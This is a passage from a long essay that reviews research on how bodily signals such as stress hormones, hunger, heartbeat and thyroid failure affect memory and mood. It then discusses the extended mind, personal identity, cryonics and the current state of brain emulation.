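These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person stressed during recall would do better than about 41 in every 100 unstressed people, instead of 50. As in Kuhlmann's experiment, stress impaired recall of emotional material most, with an effect of −0.303 for negative items and −0.385 for positive ones, compared with −0.136 for neutral ones.

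Even these figures may be too high. Shields and colleagues found signs that studies showing impaired recall were more likely to be published than studies showing no effect, though correcting for this changed their result very little. A later review, *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory*, excluded purely physical stressors such as holding a hand in ice water. Across 51 studies, it found a small benefit when the stress came after learning and the test much later, but no other effect. A reanalysis of earlier meta-analyses found no significant effect of psychosocial stress either. The evidence that cortisone tablets impair recall is therefore better than the evidence that social embarrassment does. If a woman is flustered at a party and can't remember her colleague's name, forgetting the name may have caused the stress.

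It is also unclear whether cortisol explains the effect of stress on memory. Stress raised cortisol a great deal (g = 1.62), but the studies with the largest rises didn't find the largest effects on memory. One possible reason is that cortisol doesn't act alone, since its effects on memory disappear when researchers block noradrenaline. Another is that memory suffers when cortisol is either too high or too low. *A systematic review of the pharmacological modulation of autobiographical memory specificity* raises this possibility, and Antypa, Vuilleumier and Rimmele (2026), in *Cortisol suppression impairs retrieval of emotional memory and changes its neural correlates*, found that lowering cortisol also made emotional memories harder to recall. Shields and colleagues looked for this curved relationship and did not find it, but they had only the average rise for each study, which could hide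 a curve in individuals.

The impairment of recall is temporary. In animals, according to *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction*, it begins quickly and wears off when the hormone returns to its usual level, so the memory was there all along, as it was in the fed fly. Stress at the time of learning is different because it can affect what a person stores, and calming down won't bring back something that was never stored. In *Stress drives the hippocampus to prioritize statistical prediction over episodic encoding*, people saw a series of images, some of which predicted others. The next day, those who had been under stress remembered the predictive images slightly worse than people who had not been stressed. The evidence is weak, since the impairment was not significantly larger for these images than for the rest.

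### Hunger mistaken for a mood

Bodily signals can also affect how people interpret a situation. The review *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* argues that people probably learn in childhood what a rumbling stomach means. If so, someone could also misread the signal and mistake an unpleasant feeling caused by hunger for a reaction to the person in front of her.

*Feeling Hangry?*, a 2019 paper by the psychologists Jennifer MacCormack and Kristen Lindquist, reports three experiments on how hunger affects emotion and judgement. In the first two, conducted online, more than 400 Americans said how hungry they were, saw a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant picture, and then judged whether an unfamiliar Chinese character looked pleasant. Hungrier people were more likely to dislike the character, but only after an unpleasant picture. The third was a laboratory experiment with more than 200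 students, some of whom had fasted. Some students first wrote about emotions. All of them then did a tedious computer task, but the computer crashed just before they could finish, and the experimenter blamed them for it. Among students who had not written about emotions, the hungry ones reported more stress and hatred and thought the experimenter was harsher. Hungry students who had written about emotions did not.

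MacCormack and Lindquist conclude that hunger causes an unpleasant feeling, which people interpret as a reaction to their situation unless they pay attention to the feeling itself. This fits the evidence on confabulation. However, hunger had an effect only in some conditions of each experiment, and findings of that kind often fail to replicate.

Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges in Israeli parole hearings. The judges' day had two breaks for food. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The study became a standard example of hunger overriding reason, although the researchers had not measured the judges' hunger and acknowledged that rest alone might explain the recovery.

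The legal researchers Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard asked people involved in the hearings how the court ordered its cases, and learned that the order was not random. The judges tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each prison the prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

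The psychologist Andreas Glöckner (2016) had a different explanation. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who could roughly tell which cases would be long, and did not want to start one just before lunch, would leave mostly quick rejections for the end of the session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce much of the decline in favourable rulings. He showed that the published figures greatly exaggerate the effect of hunger, though there may still be some effect. The criticisms seem right, because if missing a snack could take a judge from granting two requests in three to granting almost none, people would have noticed similar collapses every day in hospitals and schools.

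### Feeling impaired and being impaired

Research finds that hunger makes little difference to how well adults do ordinary mental tasks. Christoph Bamberg and David Moreau's *Acute effects of fasting on cognitive performance* (2025) combined 71 experiments, with 3,484 participants, that compared fasting adults with adults who had eaten. Half of the fasts lasted 12 hours or less. According to HealthDay's *Cognitive performance remains stable during short-term fasting for adults* (2025), the fasting adults' performance stayed stable. HealthDay's *Intermittent fasting doesn't affect mental ability, review finds* (2025) reports that fasting affects children more.

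Many people believe that hunger impairs their thinking. In a randomized trial, *Stable cognitive performance while adapting to intermittent fasting*, people took tests on their own devices during their first ten days of fasting. Their scores and mood remained stable, but they consistently said they concentrated less well while fasting than after eating.

The menstrual cycle also appears to affect thinking less than many people believe. Jang, Zhang and Elfenbein (2025), in *Menstrual cycle effects on cognitive performance*, cite a survey in which 35% of Americans said that menstruation affects a woman's ability to think. They combined 102 articles with 3,943 participants, covering skills including attention, memory, intelligence, creativity, and verbal and spatial ability, and found no reliable change in speed or accuracy across the cycle. Two differences in spatial ability looked significant,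 but some such results would be expected by chance among so many tests, and the best studies, which measured hormones to establish the phase, did not support them. *Menstrual Cycle and Athletic Status Interact to Influence Symptoms, Mood, and Cognition* found that women did better on attention tasks around ovulation but no worse during menstruation, though they believed that their symptoms had hurt their performance.

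These results do not contradict the work on flies and mice. Hunger changed how the animals responded to smells and sounds that signalled food, whereas most of the human tests use neutral material such as digits and shapes. A hungry person may do arithmetic as well as usual and still be quicker to notice food. The average effect can also be zero even if hunger improves some people's performance and worsens others'. But the averages do rule out the popular idea that skipping lunch makes a healthy adult generally worse at thinking.

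### The heartbeat and the spinal cord

The body also sends the brain signals that change within a second. Each time the heart contracts, pressure sensors in the arteries send a signal to the brain. In 2013 Sarah Garfinkel and colleagues showed people words timed to their heartbeat, and found that they were more likely to forget words that appeared as the heart contracted than words that appeared between beats. The effect was weaker in people who were good at sensing their own heartbeat.

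A stronger test is to change only the heart rate, which Brian Hsueh, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues did in mice in 2023. They made the animals' heart muscle sensitive to light, so that a flashing vest could set its pace. When they drove the heart at about 900 beats a minute, the mice avoided exposed places and became more cautious about pressing a lever for water when doing so might give them a shock. In safe surroundings they behaved normally. Silencing part of the insula, a brain region that processes signals from inside the body, weakened the effect. A racing heart can therefore help to cause fear as well as result from it, but only in situations that already carry some risk.

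If feelings depended entirely on signals from the body, people with spinal cord injuries should have much weaker emotions, because the injury cuts off most sensation below it. In 1966 the American psychologist George Hohmann, who had such an injury himself, interviewed 25 men with injuries at different heights. Many said they felt less anger and fear than before, particularly if the injury was high on the spine. One still acted angry at times but described it as "a mental kind of anger".

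Hohmann's men were comparing their present feelings with feelings they remembered from years earlier, and people are poor at remembering even their own opinions of a week ago. Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher (1988) compared people with spinal injuries with other people, both with and without disabilities. Those with spinal injuries reported intense emotions, and many said that they now felt some emotions more strongly than before. Feedback from the body may add something to emotion, but people can evidently have strong emotions without most of it. (The vagus nerve does not run through the spinal cord, so signals from the heart and gut still reach the brain, as do hormones.)

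### When a gland fails

A hormone shortage has much larger effects when it lasts for months. If the thyroid gland stops making enough hormone, a person often becomes slow, tired, forgetful and depressed. In 1949 the British physician Richard Asher described fourteen patients whose thyroid failure was so severe that they were psychotic. Most recovered when doctors gave them thyroid extract. Today the treatment is a daily tablet, and people who start taking it usually say they feel like themselves again. A minority still feel tired or foggy even though their blood tests are normal.

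*Sleep, Cognition and Cortisol in Addison's Disease* reports that lasting excesses of cortisol and similar hormones consistently impair the kinds of memory that depend on the hippocampus. The review also notes that thinking well requires enough cortisol, and in Addison's disease the adrenal glands make too little.

A newborn whose thyroid fails may develop a severe and permanent intellectual disability if the child goes without thyroid hormone for the first months of life, because the developing brain needs it. Many countries therefore test babies' blood in the first days after birth, and treatment within a few weeks prevents nearly all of the damage. Hormone tablets started years too late can't undo the damage, although they can restore the memory of an adult whose thyroid has failed.

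### Living with a body that doesn't move

Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brain stem, leaves people awake and able to think but almost completely paralysed. Many can communicate only by moving their eyes or blinking. In *From armchair to wheelchair* (2012), Marie-Christine Nizzi and colleagues gave 44 patients a questionnaire about their sense of identity, their body and the meaning of their life, and gave it to 20 healthy medical professionals for comparison.

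The patients' sense of identity was associated with how they saw their bodies and how much meaning they found in life. Nizzi and colleagues concluded that the paralysed body remains an important part of the identity patients experience, that patients can adapt to drastic changes, and that caregivers are bad at guessing what the experience is like. This evidence counts against the idea that the body stops mattering to a person's sense of who she is once she can no longer control it, and against the idea that losing control of it must destroy that sense.

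Still, the study of locked-in patients found correlations among people who had survived for some time and were able and willing to answer questions, and others may have fared worse. It also concerns how patients experience their identity, which bears more on what kind of person someone is than on whether she is numerically the same person. Locked-in patients still receive signals from the heart, lungs and gut, so their condition shows much more about losing movement than about losing interoception.

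### Stories about transplanted hearts

Some people believe that a transplanted heart brings part of the donor's character with it. Paul Pearsall, Gary Schwartz and Linda Russek (2002) published ten such cases, based on interviews with recipients and with the families or friends of both recipients and donors. In one, a foundry worker took to classical music after receiving the heart of a young man who had played the violin. The psychiatrist Mitchell Liester (2020) has proposed that heart cells might carry memories from donor to recipient.

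Ten striking cases prove little, because thousands of people have received hearts and nobody collects the cases in which the recipient's tastes don't match the donor's. With enough questions about food, music and hobbies, an interviewer would find a few matches between almost any two people. A better approach is to ask a whole group of patients. In Vienna, Benjamin Bunzel and colleagues (1992) interviewed 47 people who had received hearts. Of these, 79% said their personality had not changed. Another 15% said it had, but put this down to having nearly died. Three people, or 6%, thought the new heart had changed them.

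In a newer online survey by Liester and others, *Personality Changes Associated with Organ Transplants* (2024), 89% of 47 transplant recipients reported personality changes. People who felt they had changed may have been more likely to take part. Heart recipients reported about as many changes as recipients of kidneys and other organs. If the heart had a special role in storing character, they should have reported more.

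Someone might be different after a heart transplant for ordinary reasons. She has been close to death, she may feel grateful or guilty towards a stranger, and she can breathe easily and climb stairs again. The medicines she takes to stop her body rejecting the organ often include synthetic drugs similar to cortisol, which can cause elation, irritability and depression. It would be surprising if nobody changed, and none of these causes requires the heart to store the donor's memories.

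### Three different quantities

These findings about the body changing the mind measure three quantities that are easy to confuse: how much a person changes from hour to hour, how much people differ from one another in lasting ways, and how much someone loses for good.

Stress at the time of recall lowered scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because this effect, given as Hedges' g, is measured against the spread in people's scores, it can be roughly compared with the differences between people. If scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, which is about five times as much. Some of that gap is luck on the day rather than a lasting difference in memory, but stress would seldom make a person with a good memory recall less than one with a poor memory.

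People can also differ lastingly in how they respond to a bodily change. Wingenfeld's *Effects of cortisol on memory retrieval in patients with PTSD* reports a study in which cortisol impaired recall in 65 healthy people but improved it in 44 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Shields and colleagues found that stress after learning improved memory (g = 0.444) in studies that excluded women on hormonal contraceptives, but had almost no effect (g = −0.021) in studies that did not exclude them. An organ outside the brain could produce a lifelong difference of this kind. Someone whose pancreas has always released slightly too much insulin might become irritable whenever a meal was late, and her friends might reasonably regard this as part of her character, even though eating ended it each time.

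Losses of memory or judgement can reverse when the body returns to normal. The fed fly acts on its memory again once it is hungry, recall improves as cortisol falls, and most of Asher's patients recovered their sanity. Research on changes over a few hours, such as the finding that a late breakfast has almost no effect on an adult's test scores, can't show what would happen if a signal were missing for years, particularly while the brain was still developing. A few months without thyroid hormone at the start of life can permanently limit what a person is able to learn.

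## When something that affects the mind counts as part of the self

A baby who goes without thyroid hormone may never be able to learn what other children learn, yet hardly anyone would call the thyroid gland part of the mind. So having a large effect on the mind isn't what makes something part of it. Four other tests are in use: whether a thing is part of the thinking itself, whether it does the job of a mental state, whether a standard replacement would do as well, and how far it accounts for the differences between people. The tests disagree about the process that found the colleague's name for the woman at the party, the hormone cortisol, and Otto's notebook.

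### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and other defenders of the extended mind of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that an object is part of a thinker's mental equipment because it is closely connected to the thinker. The paper opens with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Similarly, a woman could keep a rock with her at all times, use it a lot and trust it completely, and it still wouldn't be part of her memory.

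Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa give an example from biology. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical where the two meet. They are closely connected, but the nerve is not part of the muscle, and releasing the chemical is not part of contracting. Cortisol looks like a similar case. It affects how well a person recalls things, but it doesn't follow that the hormone is part of remembering, let alone the gland that made it.

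Clark answered Adams and Aizawa with a parody in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, which appeared alongside their essay. In the parody, a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. This is absurd too, but only because no single neuron thinks anything, and the neuron is still part of the monkey's visual system. Clark meant that the right kind of coupling makes a notebook part of something larger that thinks, not that it makes the notebook itself a thinker. A part need not have the properties of the whole.

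This deals with the joke but doesn't settle which kind of coupling is the right kind. Clark relies on the conditions Otto's notebook meets, such as being always available and automatically trusted. Adams and Aizawa think the answer depends on what the thing itself is like. On their account, thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve *non-derived content*, meaning content that doesn't come from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but a pattern of activity in the woman's brain stands for her colleague without any such agreement. The words in Otto's notebook have their meaning only by convention, so the notebook doesn't meet this condition.

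Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of any text they see, which they can call up and read later. The stored text has only conventional meaning, but he thinks we would count it as part of a Martian's memory even while she wasn't reading it. Adams and Aizawa could say that she has a library in her head and thinks only when she reads from it. That answer is consistent, but it means that something can be inside a skull, in living tissue and in constant use, without being part of a mind.

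Clark also has a good point about ownership. A neuron in the woman's hippocampus and one in her colleague's are the same sort of thing, so their connections must determine which belongs to her mind and which to his. Even if Adams and Aizawa are right about which things can be parts of a mind, they need coupling to explain whose mind a thing is part of.

In his introduction to a collection of replies to Clark and Chalmers, the philosopher Richard Menary distinguishes one-way influence from two-way influence. A diary that merely reminds someone of an appointment affects her without being affected in return. Two dancers continually adjust to each other, and Menary thinks only this sort of mutual adjustment makes a single system. His test excludes the rock but seems to include cortisol. The brain signals the adrenal glands to release the hormone, which then causes the brain to signal for less.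 Otto's notebook meets the test less well, because an entry does nothing between the time he writes it and the time he reads it.

Menary also compares people's use of language and writing to a spider's use of its web, which he counts as part of the spider's system for catching prey. The comparison helps his opponents as much as him, because nobody thinks the web is part of the spider, though it may well be part of the hunting. Otto's notebook could likewise be part of his remembering without being part of Otto.

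Some philosophers would drop the distinction between causes and parts. Menary reports that Don Ross and James Ladyman argue that physics and economics do without it. The properties of water, for example, come from molecules constantly joining into short-lived clusters and separating again, rather than from a fixed set of components. Perhaps cognitive scientists can do without the distinction too, but a patient who wants to know whether an operation will remove part of herself needs it.

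### Doing the job of a memory

Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a memory because of the role it plays, whatever it consists of. The philosopher Michael Wheeler notes that most people in the debate now link the extended mind to functionalism in some way, and the comparison between Inga's memory and Otto's notebook depends on it.

The difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the role. If the role of memory is to store information and supply it when someone needs it, both the search that found the colleague's name and the notebook help to fill that role. But a DVD player also stores and supplies information. Adams and Aizawa reply to Clark that brains and consumer electronics process information in different ways, which is why a brain can recognize faces and use language and the electronics can't. This evidence is out of date because a phone can now do both, so they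 would have to argue that the phone does so by different principles than the brain.

A more detailed description of memory excludes the notebook. As Menary reports, the philosopher Robert Rupert points out that people recall the last items on a list especially well, and that learning new material can interfere with old. Nothing like this happens to ink on paper. But if a stroke left someone with a memory that never suffered from interference, we would say that her memory had improved, not that she no longer had one. A description detailed enough to exclude the notebook therefore also excludes clear cases of memory, while a rougher one includes things that clearly aren't part of anybody.

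Hormones raise the same problem. Ghrelin makes a mouse eat again after a meal, which is roughly what a desire for food does, so on a loose description the hormone has the role of a desire. A more careful description would include the way a desire combines with beliefs. A woman who wants soup goes to the kitchen because she believes there is soup there, whereas ghrelin only makes food more attractive in general.

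John Preston, another contributor to Menary's collection, thinks the notebook fails on a different point. People can normally say what they believe without finding out, but Otto can't say where the museum is until he has looked it up. This is a real difference between him and Inga, but it isn't decisive, because people sometimes look up their own opinions. A scholar asked about a subject she wrote on ten years ago may have to reread her article before she can say what she thinks.

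### Passing states and lasting traits

People who want to preserve brains after death, hoping that future technology will revive them, have a practical reason to ask which organs matter. Many of them argue that the brain is enough, because replacing it would greatly damage long-term memories and lasting traits, whereas the other organs affect only passing states. The distinction between states and traits dates back to at least 45 BCE, when Cicero drew it.

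The economist Tyler Cowen has doubted that cryonics, the freezing of bodies or heads for later revival, would work, partly because hormones from the gut and elsewhere affect the brain. The reply is that these hormones affect a person's mental states without determining who that person is. Doctors sometimes transfer gut bacteria from one person to another, and nobody thinks this kills the patient and creates someone new. Patients whose thyroid has failed usually say that hormone tablets make them feel like themselves again.

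Some bodily states last a lifetime, however, such as the irritability of a woman whose pancreas has always released too much insulin. Defenders of the argument admit that the line between state and trait is not sharp here, and suggest that the answer may depend on whether the condition is easy to reverse. If the woman took diazoxide, a drug that treats excess insulin, and stopped snapping at people before lunch, she would probably think her life had improved, not that she had become somebody else. The defenders expect her to feel the same about a new pancreas.

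Ease of reversal is not a very good criterion for what counts as part of the self. An antidepressant may lift a gloom that someone has had since her teens and that nobody would trace to any organ but her brain. Conversely, a lack of thyroid hormone in infancy does damage that no tablet can later undo. A better answer to the second case is that the damage now lies in how the brain grew, so a faithful copy of the brain would include it. The gland explains why a person has the brain she has, much as a school in Lyon might explain why she speaks French, and neither has to be part of her.

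A more serious problem is that what is true of each part separately may not be true of all of them together. Some people with severe epilepsy have an operation in which surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain. Gwern notes in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* that they typically recover well, though some have side effects, and that they tend to keep their memories and personalities. If being able to do without something showed that it wasn't part of a person, then half of the brain would not be part of her. If she could have managed with either half, neither would be part of her, although she can't lose both. Patients have had new hearts, kidneys and faces, but nobody has had every part replaced. Defenders answer that the brain is laid out in an orderly way. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex, for instance, respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so engineers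 could work out where to attach the nerves of a new body. This suggests that the nerves could be connected, but it doesn't tell us what the person would be like afterwards.

It also matters whether any working replacement would do or only a copy of the original. A person can live with a stranger's heart, but Otto needs his own notebook or a copy of it. The process that found the colleague's name falls in between, because its chemistry is standard but its learned paths could not be replaced with standard ones. By this test, the notebook is a better candidate for part of the self than the hormone. People who use the test to defend preserving only the brain usually assume that a person's surroundings are as replaceable as her liver, which is wrong for someone like Otto.

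Most of the evidence about replacement comes from asking patients whether they still feel like themselves. Proponents of the argument concede that this evidence is weak, since people have strong motives for seeing themselves as continuous, and cultures differ about who counts as the same person. Testing old memories, observing behaviour or asking people who knew the patient before would be better, but such data are scarce, so the argument rests mostly on the general evidence that brains produce memory and personality. Proponents are also willing to leave some of the decision to the individual, so a dancer who regards her body as essential to who she is may choose to have all of it preserved.

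### A copy in an average body

In *Cryonics and the importance of body to cognition*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, someone asked whether a map of a brain could be enough to bring a person back, given how much the body shapes thinking. One participant replied that the question should instead be how much of the variation among people comes from differences in their bodies. Everyone's thinking depends on a working heart, so that dependence doesn't distinguish one person from another. If bodily differences explain very little of the variation, the participant argued, a copy of someone's brain in a standard body would be close enough to that person for practical purposes.

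The same participant tried this on himself by imagining that a revival company replaced some of his memories with standard ones. If it replaced his memories of his marriage and family, he would look for another company. He could put up with standard memories of college and work, though he wouldn't like it. But he doubted he would notice if it replaced his memories of living in his body with a package for an averagely healthy man who started going bald in his twenties. Another participant, who had practised martial arts for years and massage for decades, was much less sure, because he didn't know how much of his skill was in his brain and how much in his nerves and muscles.

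A simple calculation shows what the argument implies. Suppose that a trait such as patience is the sum of a contribution from the brain and a contribution from the rest of the body, and that the two are independent. Let the variance of patience among people be 1, and suppose that bodies account for 5% of it. (The figure is only for illustration.) The brain's contribution then has a variance of 0.95. A copy in an average body keeps that contribution and loses the other, so what originals and copies have in common is the 0.95. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between them:

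0.95 ÷ (√1 × √0.95) = √0.95 ≈ 0.97

This correlation is very high, higher than the one usually found between people's scores when they take the same personality questionnaire twice. If the contributions follow a bell curve, a person and her copy would differ by 0.18 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two strangers.

But the contributions of brain and body are probably not independent, partly because the same genes help to build both. Gwern cites a survey of twin studies in which genetic differences accounted for about half of the variance in the average trait. That figure does not separate genes that act in the brain from genes that act in a gland.

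Another reason is that a brain spends decades adapting to its own body, which can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that when people's glands release a lot of some hormone, their neurons come to respond less to it, so that they end up about as patient as everyone else. Let the brain's and the body's contributions to patience each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of −0.9 between them. They mostly cancel out, so the variance of patience is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The body's contribution correlates with patience at 0.1 ÷ √0.2, or about 0.22. Squaring that gives 0.05, so a researcher who measured everybody's glands would again report that bodies explain 5% of the variance. But a copy with the adapted brain and an average body would correlate with its original at only 0.22. These numbers are extreme, and the copied brain might adapt again in time. Still, a finding that bodies explain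 5% of the variance is compatible with both an almost perfect copy and a very poor one.

A bodily change can also affect different people differently. Cortisol, for example, impaired recall in healthy people but improved it in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. In such cases, separate contributions can't meaningfully be added up. A high correlation across a population also doesn't guarantee an accurate copy of someone with an unusual body. If her glands are three standard deviations from the average, her copy would be off by 0.67 standard deviations even in the favourable example, more than three times the average error.

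Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought the problem was avoidable, because nobody would have to use an average body. Brain cells contain a person's DNA, and her memories include a lot about her body, so engineers could build a body close to the original. That would help with inherited differences, but less with those caused by illness, training or age.

A test that counts something as part of the self only if it explains differences between people wouldn't locate the boundary of a person, even with perfect measurements. Gwern argues that most of what a human brain does is common to all of us, and that vision alone may take up as much as a fifth of it. By this test, most of the visual system would not be part of the self, and neither would the heart. Parfit and his replica on Mars are a clearer case. At the moment of copying, no part of either man explains any difference between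 them, because there is none, yet each man's brain is still part of him.

### The three cases side by side

| Question | Retrieving a name | Cortisol | Otto's notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it part of the thinking itself? | Yes, unless only conscious thinking counts | Probably not, as a nerve is not part of a muscle, though its influence runs both ways | Disputed, and even if so, it may not be part of Otto |
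| Does it do the job of a mental state? | Yes | Only if one describes the job very loosely | Yes on a rough description, no on a fine one |
| Would a standard replacement do? | Not for the learned paths | Yes, in most adults | No, though an exact copy would |
| Do people differ because of it? | Yes, a great deal | Somewhat, by an unknown amount | Yes, in what they can look up |

Cortisol does worse than the notebook on most rows, which is a problem for anyone who draws the boundary of the self at the skin. They can reply that only the first row is about parts, while the third and fourth are about what would make someone qualitatively similar to her. This seems correct, and it means that a good score on those two rows isn't enough to make Otto's notebook part of Otto. But it also means that these tests don't help animalists, who have to argue that the gland is part of her because it is part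 of the organism, and that she is the organism.

### When other people say that someone has gone

Whether a copy is close enough also depends on which traits matter most. An error in copying someone's honesty may be worse than one in copying her taste in music. Psychologists have studied this by asking which changes make people say someone is no longer the same person. The famous case is Phineas Gage, a mild and responsible young man until 1848, when a 13-pound iron bar went through his skull. He became impulsive and foul-tempered, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

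Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who gets a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In one version Jim is unchanged, and in the others he loses a single ability. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories of his life or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

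In another of their experiments, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently changed one of 62 features of a person's mind, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100%. Moral features averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and perception about 40% or a little less. Knowing how to ride a bicycle scored near the bottom, below needing glasses. Locke and many philosophers after him would have expected memory to score higher.

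The results also hold for real patients. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people from online support groups, mostly patients' partners. The patients had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour first, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents reported how much the patient had changed in a long list of traits, whether they still knew who the patient was, and whether the patient was the same person underneath or ever seemed like a stranger. Frontotemporal dementia changed perceived identity most and ALS least, although the three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same degree.

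Moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change. With the other symptoms held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in moral change went with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure was 0.15 for trouble with language and practically zero for memory loss. Memory may matter more than this suggests, however. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate was 0.28 for memory loss and 0.52 for moral change. The memory estimate was not statistically significant, but a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. The same person also rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a hurt or exhausted spouse may have marked both down. And *Putting your money where your self is* notes that the line between moral and other traits is blurred, since Strohminger and Nichols counted conscientiousness as moral.

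These findings are not about numerical identity, although Strohminger and Nichols first presented them that way. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues gave people a version of the Gage story in which an accident makes a kind man cruel or a cruel man kind. When asked whether he was still the same person, people were more inclined to say no if he had become cruel, as in earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Tobia. They were then asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two onlookers who disagree about the case. More than 90% said one, whichever way he had changed. Participants also agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character, which makes sense only if he is the same man. Urminsky and Bartels give the everyday example of someone who says "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and also that he visited her today,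 and sees no contradiction.

So the judgments mostly answer the characterization question, which asks what kind of person someone is, from the point of view of others rather than her own. They also bear on what people care about, because in the dementia study the change in perceived identity accounted for the whole link between moral change and a worsening relationship. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that similarity can't explain all such findings and that people are partly expressing views about personal identity proper, though its experiments could not fully separate judgments of similarity from judgments of identity.

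When researchers ask specifically about numerical identity, people's answers depend less on memory and morals and more on the brain. In four experiments with 2,446 participants, most people said that a man whose entire brain had been replaced with someone else's was now a different individual. A substantial minority disagreed, as an animalist would if the rest of the organism had stayed alive throughout.

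## What an incomplete copy of a person would preserve

Nobody can copy a human brain yet, and researchers' models of much smaller brains all leave out a great deal. The first copies of people would probably have similar gaps, so it helps to know what they are before asking whether an incomplete copy could be the person.

### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation of a brain produces the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. An emulation must do so through the same internal causes, at whatever level of detail its makers have chosen. The 2025 report covers five animals, and research is much further along with the small ones.

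| Animal | Wiring of the brain | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | Nervous system, body and surroundings together reproduce basic behaviour |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps for adults | Whole-brain models predict how neurons respond in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way in 2025 | Mostly single circuits, such as those that control the eyes |
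| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with many connections inferred |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very simplified networks of human size, as tests of feasibility |

Researchers have to slice and photograph a dead brain to map its wiring, but they can learn how its neurons behave only by recording from it while it is alive. Nobody has yet recorded from 90% of the neurons in any brain at once. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other experiments or adjust them until the model fits.

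Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter the responses of many neurons at once. Brains use hundreds of these signals, but researchers have good sensors for only 12 to 15 of them. A fly that has learned to link a smell with sugar acts on that memory only when it is hungry. A model with the fly's wiring but no hunger signal might contain the memory but be unable to switch between using and ignoring it.

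Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain also leave out long-term changes in the connections between neurons. A brain emulated without those changes could not form new memories. It would be more impaired than the amnesic patient H.M., who could still learn to trace a star in a mirror.

### A fly that walks to its dinner

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The company's later account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest.

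The program runs a loop every 15 milliseconds. Simulated sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and the model calculates which neurons fire next. The program then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and translates it into an instruction to turn, speed up, clean the antennae or eat. A real fly has more than 1,000 such command neurons. Separate controllers, trained to imitate how flies walk, move the legs.

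The fly's own wiring contributes to the eating and cleaning, but the leg movements are a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense of the word. Eon Systems says that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the fly does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

Other neuroscientists were harsher. Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington published the results of a project begun the previous December. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they joined a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the combination until it walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot be the source of the ability to walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-writer of the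 2025 review, conceded that his fly is "not a full blown copy". But Brunton's result does not undermine the earlier findings about feeding and grooming, because Shiu's model produced those without such training.

A burst of new demonstrations appeared in September 2026, after researchers released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that the map contained over 166,000 neurons and that software engineers had it playing video games. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations did not cover the whole path from sensing to moving, and the one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

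### Six copies of one woman

Suppose engineers can do far better than this, and the woman who forgot her colleague's name at the party has just died. She kept a diary for thirty years and wrote addresses and appointments in notebooks. She played the piano. She was always short-tempered when lunch was late, because her pancreas released slightly too much insulin. The engineers could copy a larger or smaller part of this.

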